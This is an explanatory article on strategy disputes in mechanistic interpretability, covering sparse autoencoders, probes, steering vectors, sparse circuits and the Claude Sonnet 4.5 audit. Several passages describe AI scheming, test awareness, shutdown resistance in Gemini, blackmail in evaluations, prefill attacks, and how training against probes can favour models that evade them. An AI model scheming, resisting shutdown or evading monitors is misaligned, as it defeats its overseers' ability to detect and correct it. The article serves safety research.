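# Research strategy disputes within mechanistic interpretability

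## What mechanistic interpretability is and what its researchers have to choose

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that tries to explain how neural networks produce their outputs by examining the numbers inside them. Developers of modern AI systems design a training process that adjusts a very large set of numbers until the system performs well. They do not write the procedures the system follows, and they usually do not know what procedure the numbers amount to. In 2021, researchers at the AI company Anthropic compared the field's work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. The blog post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) still quotes that passage to explain what the field is for.

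Researchers hope mechanistic interpretability will bring both scientific and practical benefits. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review with 29 authors, lists among them monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning and predicting how they will act in unfamiliar situations. It defines understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to accomplish some other practical goal. Much of the disagreement in the field is about which of these two abilities to aim for.

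### Inside a network

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by other numbers, called weights, and adds up the results. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed afterwards, so a language model uses the same weights for a question about tax law as for a question about bridges. The numbers that flow through the layers are called activations, and they differ with every input.

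A neuron is one hidden unit in a layer, and its activation is a single number. In a language model, the neurons are in the feed-forward layers, also called MLP layers. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, studied an image classifier called InceptionV1 and found neurons that each respond to curved edges in one orientation and that collectively cover all the angles. They also traced circuits, which are sets of connected components that carry out a particular behaviour. One circuit detects cars by combining signals from the previous layer for windows near the top of an image patch and wheels near the bottom.

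Curvature and "car" are both features, meaning properties of the input or of the model's own state that the network represents internally. Some features line up with a single neuron, but many do not, and researchers look for those as directions. A layer's activations can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. A direction in that space is a fixed mixture of neurons, and the further the point lies along it, the more strongly the feature is present. The standard example comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a model represents words. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result close to the list for "queen", which suggests that gender has its own direction.

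Researchers have not settled what counts as a feature. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) worked with a definition they conceded was slightly circular: features are properties to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They thought "any function of the input" was too broad and "any concept that humans understand" too narrow, since a network that predicts protein folding might pick out a chemical structure that no chemist knows yet.

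Individual neurons are an awkward unit of study because some respond to unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues called such neurons polysemantic. The usual explanation for them is the superposition hypothesis, that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features' directions overlap. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*. This overlap causes interference, because one active feature looks like slight activity in its neighbours. If each feature is rare, though, overlapping features seldom occur together and interference stays low. A network could store "car" across neurons that mostly detect dogs, so long as cars and dogs do not often appear in the same picture. Olah and colleagues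 reported such a case in InceptionV1, but one of them, Cammarata, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* in October 2026 that they had misread it.

Researchers test whether a component matters by removing it or replacing its activations and seeing what changes in the output. This method, called ablation, is the usual test of an explanation's faithfulness, or how closely it matches what the network computes. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, found a feature that was active on apostrophes. Removing it weakened the prediction of the letter "s" more than any other prediction. An "s" usually follows the apostrophe in possessives and in words like "let's".

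### Sparse autoencoders

If features overlap, a researcher has to separate them before reading them. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. Write *x* for the model's activations at one point in a text. The autoencoder approximates them as

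$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here *b* is a bias, a fixed starting point. Each *d<sub>i</sub>* is the direction of one of the *F* dictionary items, and *f<sub>i</sub>(x)* is the strength with which that item is present. The autoencoder computes the strengths from the activations themselves:

$$f_i(x) = \max(0,\; w_i \cdot x + c_i)$$

A strength can therefore never be negative, and it is often exactly zero. Training looks for the values of *b*, *d*, *w* and *c* that minimise, on average over many activations,

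$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The squared error measures how far the sum is from the original. The other term, the sparsity penalty, multiplies each strength by the length of its direction, adds up the results, and scales the total by λ, which the researcher chooses. Length is included because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions very long.

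An invented example with two neurons shows the trade-off between the two terms. Suppose the dictionary has three directions, each of length 1: (1, 0) for "bridge", (0, 1) for "San Francisco" and (0.6, 0.8) for "the Golden Gate Bridge". The bias is (0.5, 0), λ is 0.5 and the activation is (3.5, 4.2). The "bridge" and "San Francisco" directions, at strengths 3 and 4.2, reproduce the activation exactly, so the error is 0 and the penalty is 0.5 × 7.2 = 3.6. The Golden Gate direction alone, at strength 5, gives (0.5, 0) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.5, 4.0). Its squared error is 0.2² = 0.04 and its penalty is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, for a total of 2.54. Training therefore favours the single direction, even though it is slightly wrong. The missing 0.2 is reconstruction error, and if the model uses it, the dictionary does not show how.

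At full scale, Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, the largest with about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token (a word or a piece of one), and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Roughly 65% of the features in the largest SAE were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. One of the active features responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures, although the SAE's training data contained only text.

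The training objective doesn't measure whether a person can understand the dictionary items or whether the model uses them, so researchers have to check both afterwards. To test readability, Cunningham and colleagues had a language model look at texts that activate a feature, write a description, and then use the description to predict the feature's activations on other texts. Closer predictions earned a higher score. Their features scored higher than neurons and several older decompositions in the early layers of a small model, but the advantage almost vanished in the final layer.

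### Probes and steering vectors

An SAE produces a list of features without researchers specifying in advance what to look for. Researchers who already have a concept in mind can use methods that need less compute, such as a linear probe, which is a simple classifier fitted to activations with labelled examples. To build a probe for truth, they would run a model on a few hundred statements, half of them false, and record the activations at one layer. They would then fit a direction *w* and an offset *b* so that *w · x + b* is positive for the true statements and negative for the false ones. Scoring new statements with the probe takes very little compute. Its weakness, as Sharkey and colleagues point out, is that it detects correlations. If the true statements in the training set also happened to be shorter, the probe may be detecting length rather than truth.

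A steering vector is a tool for changing behaviour. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, made one from a single contrasting pair of prompts, "Love" and "Hate". They ran the model on each prompt, recorded the activations at the same layer, subtracted one set from the other, and added the difference, multiplied by a strength *c*, to the activations *h* while the model processed a new prompt:

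$$h' = h + c\,(h_{\text{Love}} - h_{\text{Hate}})$$

Given the opening "I hate you because", the unmodified model continued with an insult, while the steered model continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". Adding a vector for weddings at the best layer of the small model GPT-2-XL raised the share of completions that turned to weddings from about 2% to more than 90%.

Later versions average over many prompts on each side, but the main problem remains. The two sets often differ in length, syntax or answer format as well as in the intended concept, and *AutoLexSteer* (2026) warns that the resulting direction may encode those differences instead of the concept.

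### From vision circuits to the changes of direction

The present field began with image models. Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, proposed in 2020 that researchers could study features and circuits much as biologists study cells. A follow-up, *Curve Circuits* (2021), put the idea to a hard test by working out the curve-detection procedure from InceptionV1's weights and then building by hand an artificial network that approximates the original neurons. Polysemantic neurons prevented researchers from doing this everywhere. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues, at Anthropic and Harvard, developed the superposition hypothesis and produced superposition in tiny artificial networks. The hypothesis suggested a solution, because mathematicians already had methods for recovering sparse, overlapping signals. In 2023 Cunningham and colleagues applied SAEs to small language models, and Anthropic applied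 them to a one-layer model. Templeton and colleagues applied them to a production model in May 2024, but cautioned that their set of features was incomplete and that they lacked a rigorous way to tell whether it captured the model's computations.

Large teams then began to change direction. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, with disappointing results on several practical tests. In December 2025 Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had moved from complete reverse engineering to problems directly relevant to making advanced AI safe. In 2026 Lindsey (2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, towards research likely to affect safety work at once or within 6 to 18 months. Neither company has dropped the older tools. Anthropic's *Circuits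 Updates* (2026) for June included a new variant of the SAE, and DeepMind's researchers still recommend SAEs for finding things nobody thought to look for. Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that most neurons in large models are readable as they are, which would make the original programme easier than its founders had feared.

Besides these three companies, the main groups include OpenAI, where the vision work began, and two nonprofits. Transluce builds automated tools for studying AI systems, and the Alignment Research Center looks for explanations of networks that are precise enough to treat mathematically. University laboratories do a large share of the research; the review by Sharkey and colleagues has academic co-authors from MIT, Harvard, Northeastern, Tel Aviv and Melbourne, among others.

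### A field without an agreed definition

These groups do not agree on what the name of their field covers. Sharkey and colleagues reserve it for work on the mechanisms by which a network solves a general class of problems, as opposed to the reasons for one particular decision. Nanda and colleagues cast the net wider. For them "mechanistic" means concerned with a model's internals, its weights and activations, and "interpretability" means understanding or explaining its behaviour. Crossing the two gives four kinds of research:

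| | Understanding or explaining | Other uses |
|---|---|---|
| **White-box methods (use the internals)** | Mechanistic interpretability | Model internals |
| **Black-box methods (do not)** | Black-box interpretability | Standard machine learning |

Steering a model away from an unwanted behaviour, without explaining the behaviour, belongs under "model internals". Reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before an answer, is black-box interpretability. DeepMind's team used to work only in the top-left cell but now includes everything except standard machine learning in its scope.

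Nanda and colleagues consider the label unimportant, but it affects which results count as successes for the field. A successful use of a steering vector counts under their wider definition and is arguably irrelevant under a strict one. The strict definition would also exclude much celebrated work. They think SAEs do not qualify as reverse engineering, because the approximation error is too large and the method describes what a network represents but reveals little about how it computes.

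### The choices

Researchers starting a project have to decide how complete an explanation to aim for and what kind of model to study. A researcher may be able to account for every weight in a toy network, but behaviours such as evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, appear in large and recent models. Researchers also have to choose whether to explore openly or test a specific hypothesis, and whether to invent a method or try existing ones first. Some spend months on a single circuit, while others automate the search and cover many behaviours less thoroughly. Because no experiment conclusively confirms an explanation, they each have to judge how much evidence is enough before moving on.

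Four positions on these choices recur in the debate. Supporters of ambitious interpretability think a full and rigorous account of how networks operate is worth pursuing and may be achievable. Supporters of pragmatic interpretability, including Nanda and colleagues, choose their work by its success on proxy tasks and use whatever method succeeds. Proxy tasks are measurable tasks on today's models that are meant to track progress towards a larger safety goal. Nanda and colleagues wrote in 2025 that Lindsey's team at Anthropic follows its curiosity about the newest models and mostly saves objective tasks for a final check. Sceptics doubt that any of these approaches does much for AI safety.

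## The case for full reverse engineering

Researchers who look inside a network for a particular thing can usually find something that resembles it. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, gives the example of a detector for dog heads. One layer of an image classifier may contain detectors for snouts, fur and eyes but none for whole heads. A linear probe trained on that layer will still pick out dog heads accurately, because the three together predict them, and the researcher will report a feature that the layer does not have.

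Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, wanted to work upwards from features, weights and circuits. Mathematical reasoning can settle claims about a small enough circuit, and with enough effort researchers might break down claims about a whole model into claims about circuits. Olah did not expect anyone to do all their work at that level. Mathematicians rarely argue from axioms and programmers rarely write machine instructions, but both can return to the lower level when they need to check something.

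A large model has too many features to read one by one, so full reverse engineering depends on those features being organised. Image models contain families of features that differ only in orientation, size or colour, and some language models seem to have neurons for a particular word in a particular language. Olah also hoped that the same features and circuits would recur across networks, so that work on one model would carry over to others.

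Olah wanted to support safety claims that cover every possible input, such as "a model will never lie". Machine learning normally measures average performance over a set of typical inputs, and a model can have an excellent average but still fail disastrously in rare cases. If researchers had a complete list of features, they might be able to check each one. Olah called this idea vague and highly speculative, and thought the research direction had a significant chance of failing.

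In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a more modest goal than Olah's. He proposed that developers scan a new model for tendencies to deceive or seek power and for weaknesses that users could exploit, adjust its training, and scan it again, much as a doctor orders an MRI before and after treatment. Anthropic wanted interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, which would not require a guarantee about every input. Amodei would "bet strongly" on a working scan within 5 to 10 years, but feared that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic had so far found some 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts. By December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team had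 turned to work with nearer-term benefits.

### Gao's argument

The fullest recent defence of the ambitious position is *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) by Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher writing in a personal capacity. It appeared in the same month that Google DeepMind announced it was abandoning complete reverse engineering.

Gao's first reason is that the same behaviour often fits two explanations. A model that shares its developers' aims may give the same answers on every test as one that is scheming, meaning that it hides other aims until it can act on them. Gao compares behavioural testing to debugging with print statements, where each run yields a few bits of information and the programmer may draw the wrong conclusion from them. A debugger shows the program's internal state and can expose several false assumptions at once.

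Supporters of pragmatic interpretability also look inside models, so this reason does not by itself favour a complete account. Gao's second reason is stronger: future AI systems will probably be very different from today's, and a safety method that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning. Gao compares such a method to broken software that someone fixed by changing settings until it ran. Researchers who know why a method works can better judge which changes would break it. This argument assumes that some of what they learn from today's networks will still be true of later ones. Olah similarly hopes that features and circuits will recur across networks.

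Gao argues that progress in ambitious work can be measured, although critics complain that nobody can tell whether it is getting anywhere. For features, researchers can write an explanation of when a feature is active, simulate its activations from that explanation, put the simulated activations into the model and measure how much its performance drops. For circuits, they can use causal scrubbing, a strict test that swaps activations the explanation treats as interchangeable or irrelevant. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest tests Gao's team can devise, so researchers use weaker tests and tighten them as methods improve.

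Gao takes the zeros as evidence that the field still has ways to measure its progress. They also create a bad incentive, because a researcher who meets a stricter standard may produce a circuit that looks no more impressive than the last one. Gao wants the field to give more credit for rigour. But a test on which every method scores zero cannot rank them, so for now the case for full reverse engineering depends on the weaker tests and on whether progress on them leads towards passing the strict ones.

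### Networks trained to be readable

Gao's main evidence is an experiment from the previous month, in which Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small language models with almost all the weights set to zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). In an ordinary (dense) model, each neuron connects to thousands of others. If a neuron can have only a few connections, the model cannot easily spread one concept over many neurons, so the team hoped that training would give each concept its own place.

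The models were transformers, the design behind current language models, trained on Python code. After every training step, the program kept the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. It kept all the weights at first and fewer as training went on, until about 1 in 1,000 remained nonzero in the sparsest models. The team also restricted activations, but much more mildly, leaving about one in four nonzero.

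The team then wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two continuations of a piece of code. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string, which determines whether `.add` or `+=` should come next. For each task, an automatic search looked for the smallest circuit that could still do the job. It worked on nodes, which are neurons, attention channels, and the points where a layer reads from or writes to the list of numbers that all layers share. Each node has a switch *m<sub>i</sub>*, set to 1 to keep the node and 0 to delete it:

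$$x_i' = m_i\,x_i + (1 - m_i)\,\bar{x}_i$$

Here *x<sub>i</sub>* is the node's activation and *x̄<sub>i</sub>* is its average over the training data, so a deleted node carries no information about the current input. The search minimised

$$L_{\text{task}} + \alpha \sum_i m_i$$

where *L*<sub>task</sub> is the error on the task and α is a price for each node kept. The target error was 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

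Sparse models had circuits about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model that predicted code equally well. The circuit for closing a string with the matching quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges, where each edge is a single nonzero weight. One early neuron is active on any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head, a component that copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it selects the matching mark. The model still does the task if the researchers delete everything outside the circuit, but does it badly if they delete only the circuit.

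The bracket-counting circuit gives better evidence of understanding, because it led to predictions that could have failed. The model has to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list sits inside another. One attention head estimates the nesting depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, so two open brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100. Gao and colleagues reasoned that the model should therefore close a very long nested list with one bracket instead of two, and that a stray open bracket in a code comment should cause the opposite error. Both predictions held for the whole model, and long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability.

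The team studied only three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each, and chose them because they looked simple. They could only partly explain the third, which tracks the type of a variable.

Gao's essay contrasts these results with a well-known 2022 circuit in the small model GPT-2 that picks the right name to complete a sentence. That circuit contains over two dozen whole attention heads with 64 channels each, for a total of more than 1,500 channels, and does not cover the MLP layers. Gao's team explained behaviours that Gao considers about as complex with half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison favours the new work because OpenAI trained its models to be easy to explain, while the 2022 researchers studied an existing model. Gao concedes the difference but expects the technique to extend to existing models.

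Sparse models are easier to read, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Graphics chips are fast because they multiply solid blocks of numbers, so they handle scattered zeros inefficiently. Making a model of fixed size sparser also worsens its predictions. Adding neurons while holding the number of nonzero weights constant improves both ability and readability, but Gao and colleagues could not keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. In a separate note, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao describes having to train new models as a drawback that the team accepts because the resulting circuits are so clean.

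OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) calls the project "a very ambitious bet" and suggests reducing the compute it needs by either training sparse models more efficiently or extracting sparse circuits from dense models. The team has started on extraction by training a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate its activations into those of an existing dense model and back. The researchers gave both models a string that opened with a double quotation mark, changed the sparse model's quotation-type channel to "single", and translated the change into the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A similar test with colons had a weaker effect.

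Gao and colleagues hope eventually to build readable models as capable as GPT-3, or to use bridges on a narrow subject such as deception. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on Gao's forum post announcing the paper, asked how the method would extend to larger circuits, since a model's high-level goals presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

### What later tests found

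In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026), Jacob Drori tried to reproduce the results with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Drori confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits on two of three tasks and found a weaker advantage on the third. Drori then asked whether the models actually used these circuits.

In one deliberately absurd test, the circuit had to continue a sentence such as "when rita went to the woods" with "when" for a girl's name and "is" for a boy's. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95% accuracy, although the model had no reason to have learned this task. The circuit for the real task, choosing "she" or "he", had about 10 nodes.

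Another test used sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". In all the examples used for the search, the two people were of opposite sexes, so a circuit could choose the right pronoun by matching the sex of the first person or by taking the opposite of the second person's. The full model must have been matching the first person, because it was right 81% of the time when both people were of the same sex. Many of the extracted circuits used the other rule and failed on those sentences.

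Drori concluded that the search method was flawed, and left open whether sparse training itself is promising. Drori also deleted nodes by setting them to zero instead of to their averages, which produced smaller but perhaps less faithful circuits. Even so, the results mean that a small circuit with a good score is weak evidence about what the model does. The evidence for OpenAI's bracket predictions is stronger, because the team tested them on the complete model.

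Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested individual weights instead of choosing tasks. They set one nonzero weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. To pass, a rule had to account for at least 75% of the weight's effect, and restoring the weight everywhere the rule did not apply could recover at most 25%. On fresh text, rules passed reliably for 15% of the sampled nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model and 9.6% in a sparse model of Drori's, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. Sparse training makes individual weights easier to describe, but about 85% of those sampled from OpenAI's model still had no short description that passed.

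Size remains a problem. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) used models with about 416 million parameters, trained to predict steps in formal proofs, but set at most 90% of their weights to zero. That leaves roughly 40 million nonzero weights, within the range OpenAI had reached. The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still describes readability beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights as a challenge.

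### Two other routes

Parameter decomposition starts from an ordinary trained model and splits its weights into simple parts. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix *W* approximately as a sum,

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c\, v_c^{\top}$$

in which each part reads one direction in the incoming activations, *v<sub>c</sub>*, and writes one direction in the output, *u<sub>c</sub>*. A second network estimates how much each part matters for a given input, and training pushes it to mark as few parts as possible as important. An adversarial search then weakens the unimportant parts in whatever combination disturbs the output most, and training penalises the disturbance. The combinations matter because two parts can cancel each other out. Removing both changes nothing, so both look unimportant, although removing either one alone would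 change the answer. A commenter under Drori's post suspected that cancellations of this kind produce misleading circuits, and proposed the same adversarial test as a remedy.

Bushnaq and colleagues, most of them at Goodfire or the research training programme MATS, applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition had about 10,000 active parts, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each token. They also edited the model by hand, changing what a single part writes so that the model turned emoticons into surprised faces. They had picked this task because it looked easy, and conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples did it with fewer side effects. With only the important parts switched on, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12% of its training. The decomposition held up fairly well against about 20 steps of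 the adversarial search, but it got worse as the search ran longer and had failed completely by 160 steps. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) has since applied a related method to Qwen-3-8B, a model over 100 times larger, by tying each part to the activation features it reads or writes. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025) presents parameter decomposition as one sign of how young the field is, with perhaps fewer than 150 full-time researchers worldwide.

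The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate how often a model will do something catastrophic without waiting for an example. If a failure occurs on one input in a billion, a million test runs have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing it. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes algorithms that calculate a network's average behaviour from its weights and a description of its inputs, without running it on samples. ARC calls such an estimate mechanistic if it never assumes that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen, though Winer admits the term has no clear definition. In its Matching Sampling Principle, ARC conjectures that every network design has a mechanistic method that does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of that design. ARC has an algorithm that beats sampling for simple feed-forward networks with random weights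 and random inputs. Trained networks contain structure that random ones lack, so ARC plans to detect that structure as training adds it and pass it to the estimator. Developers would then train the model until its estimated risk was acceptably low. ARC still needs a way to handle realistic inputs, such as the questions people ask ChatGPT, and a mathematical definition of good behaviour.

### Whether anyone could hold the result

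A commenter on Gao's essay doubted that full understanding is a coherent goal. If it means that a person can answer any question about a model, the commenter thought it unattainable, because models absorb much of the world's detail and no human can hold it all. Looking up only the details relevant to a question does not help, since a perfect answer also requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model makes it wrong.

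Gao's side could settle for answers that are much more reliable than those pragmatic methods provide, but the commenter had become less hopeful about that too. In real networks, some components take over when a researcher removes others, and some attention heads push against the right answer, so even informal arguments about what a part does are hard to make. If ambitious researchers lowered their goal that far, the commenter saw little reason to distinguish their work from pragmatic interpretability. Still, the commenter liked most of the ambitious projects and wanted them to continue, partly because they seemed more likely to apply to very different future systems.

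Olah's essay contains a partial answer. Mathematicians trust results that none of them could write out from the axioms, because they can check any step they doubt. That works only if the steps fit together, and Drori's circuits did not match the model, even though each looked sensible. ARC's plan would instead have an estimator do the calculation, so no person would have to keep the detail in mind.

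Another commenter defended ambitious work because it could eventually achieve more. Many pragmatic methods find a signal of bad behaviour, such as a probe's score for deception, and then select or train models to reduce that signal. Enough selection or training of this kind favours models that behave badly without producing the signal. Researchers who understood the cause of the behaviour could correct it directly, and their measurements might be harder to evade.

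The commenter's condition was that the work has to succeed in time. In the commenter's view, "promising" should mean that a project could produce useful results given ten years of effort, perhaps with a great deal of AI labour. Olah had hoped in 2023 to minimise that labour, because people who rely on AI to audit AI have to trust the AI doing the auditing.

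## The case for task-driven work

Google DeepMind's interpretability team also wants its research to be useful within about ten years, but it no longer expects full reverse engineering to achieve that. Its priority is to help artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, turn out well. The team takes seriously the possibility that AGI is only two to five years away, and it favours work that would help in that case. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that the team's approach would still be right if AGI were 20 years away, because researchers would get further by taking short steps and checking each one.

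The case also rests on a loss of confidence in ambitious work. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in July 2025 that he had once seen interpretability as having a low chance of an enormous benefit, but now saw a high chance of a moderate one. The team gave its technical reasons that December. SAEs still had a large reconstruction error that showed no sign of going away. When researchers ablate one component, others often compensate, which makes the results hard to interpret. Models had also begun to write long chains of reasoning and use outside tools, so much of their behaviour no longer came from a single pass through the network. Networks designed to be readable, such as OpenAI's sparse models, showed no sign of becoming efficient enough for the most capable systems.

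The team thinks that networks contain some clear structure, which accounts for the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. Interpretability has succeeded with the clear structure but made little progress on the tail. The team is willing to leave the tail unexplained, which is safe only if it does not produce dangerous behaviour. Wiblin raised the worry with Nanda that researchers might understand 90% of a model and miss deception in the rest. Nanda did not deny this, but argued that no field of safety research should promise certainty and that developers will need several imperfect safeguards at once.

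The team therefore chose goals that it could pursue with incomplete explanations. *How Can Interpretability Researchers Help AGI Go Well?* (2025), a companion post on research areas by Google DeepMind's researchers, proposes investigating, for example, whether a model that inserted a security hole into important monitoring code was scheming or merely confused. The post calls this "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". It requires explaining one event, whereas Olah's hope of showing that a model will never lie requires a claim about every input. The post also recommends using probes that need little compute to watch for misbehaviour while a model runs, and comparing a model before and after safety training to find out what the training changed.

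### From a distant goal to a task for today

A focused project starts with a theory of change, an account of how the research could make AGI go better. Researchers use this to derive a North Star, an intermediate goal such as stopping future models from behaving differently when tested. They cannot measure success on models that do not exist yet, so they look for a proxy task, such as suppressing this difference in a current model that shows it. Before committing to a task, they ask whether success would convince them that they were closer to the North Star.

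In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) added two more criteria for choosing a problem. The problem should suit the skills of interpretability researchers, and it should already occur in today's models. Those skills include manipulating a model's internals, coming up with unexpected explanations and testing rival hypotheses about messy behaviour.

Proxy tasks can measure understanding too. In one, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and others who did not know the goal tried to discover it. The team admires this test but notes that the investigators had access to a dataset that included some obviously suspicious training documents, so some of the successful methods amounted to an elaborate text search. Any proxy becomes misleading if researchers optimise for it too hard. A lie detector that responds only when a model writes "I should lie now" could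 get a perfect score and still miss strategic deception.

A commenter on the team's post gave prefill attacks as another example. In these, a researcher writes the first words of a model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and lets the model continue. This works well today, but the commenter expected more capable models to detect it. A researcher who compared methods only on current models might therefore choose the wrong one. The commenter suggested trying prefill attacks on a model trained to recognize them.

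Once they have a task, researchers try the simplest methods first: prompting, steering, probing, prefill attacks and reading the model's chain of thought. In the team's study of why Gemini resisted being shut down, reading its reasoning and changing the prompt were enough to explain the behavior. The team still wants researchers to develop new methods, but only after the standard ones have failed on a worthwhile task, and to compare the new methods with the standard ones.

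Exploratory projects start from curiosity. Researchers choose a setting that resembles important aspects of future systems, which for the DeepMind team normally rules out toy models. They then follow whatever looks interesting for a fixed period, and DeepMind aims for two weeks. Every few days the researchers ask what the main idea is, and at the end they look for a proxy task that could confirm that idea. If they cannot find one, they may extend the period once. The team used a looser version of this process on transcripts from the training of Gemini 3 Pro. It got little done until it set a tentative goal of finding strange behaviour, and then found some evaluation awareness and outbursts such as "My trust in reality is fading".

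The final check should be stated at least partly in terms from outside the field. A researcher might report that an SAE feature affects the model and that the texts that activate it most strongly seem to be about evaluations. The team considers it stronger evidence to show that a vector made from evaluation-related prompts changes how often the model resorts to blackmail, because even someone who doubts that SAE features mean anything can count the blackmail attempts.

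One project that the team supervised passed this check. Its researchers were studying false answers when they found features that seemed active only for people or things the model knew facts about. Steering with these features made the model invent answers when it would otherwise have admitted ignorance, or admit ignorance on easy questions. Many vectors could disrupt a model's answers in this way, but the researchers had not used refusals to search for these features, so the connection was less likely to be a coincidence.

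### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

The team's motivating example came from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic ran it through scenarios designed to tempt it into misconduct. It never misbehaved, but it often wrote that it was being tested. According to the DeepMind post, when Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness, the model showed misaligned behaviour roughly 8% of the time. DeepMind's team saw this as a case of researchers using interpretability to repair a safety test that had stopped working, with a simple method and very partial understanding.

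The details in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), its safety report on the model, make the result less dramatic. The researchers first trained an SAE and compared an early version of the model with the final one. Features for fake or fictional content were among those that had grown most on the misalignment tests, which suggested that the model might be recognising tests without mentioning it. The researchers then assembled 14 vectors. Ten were SAE features, and four came from contrasting pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They subtracted each vector from the activations at every token, tuning the strengths by hand so that the effect was large but the output stayed coherent.

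| Test | Runs in which the unsteered model mentioned being tested | Misaligned runs, unsteered | Misaligned runs, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic temptations (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the vector |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | a few percent at most |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The 8% is therefore close to the highest result from 14 attempts on one of three test sets. Most of the vectors produced misbehaviour rates of 1% to 5%, or no misbehaviour. The 8% figure is better as evidence that recognising tests affects behaviour than as an estimate of how often the model would misbehave if it believed the situation was real. Even at its worst, the steered model misbehaved no more often than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved on about 11% of the synthetic prompts and more than 40% of the sabotage prompts. Anthropic concluded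 that evaluation awareness explained some, but not all, of the improvement over earlier models.

DeepMind's post also describes Sonnet 4.5 as choosing the most ethical action to pass the test, but Anthropic found no evidence that the model was trying to fool its evaluators. Anthropic suspected that recognising a test simply reminded the model of its ethical principles. In longer simulated conversations, the steered model tended to comply with harmful instructions but did not pursue harmful goals of its own.

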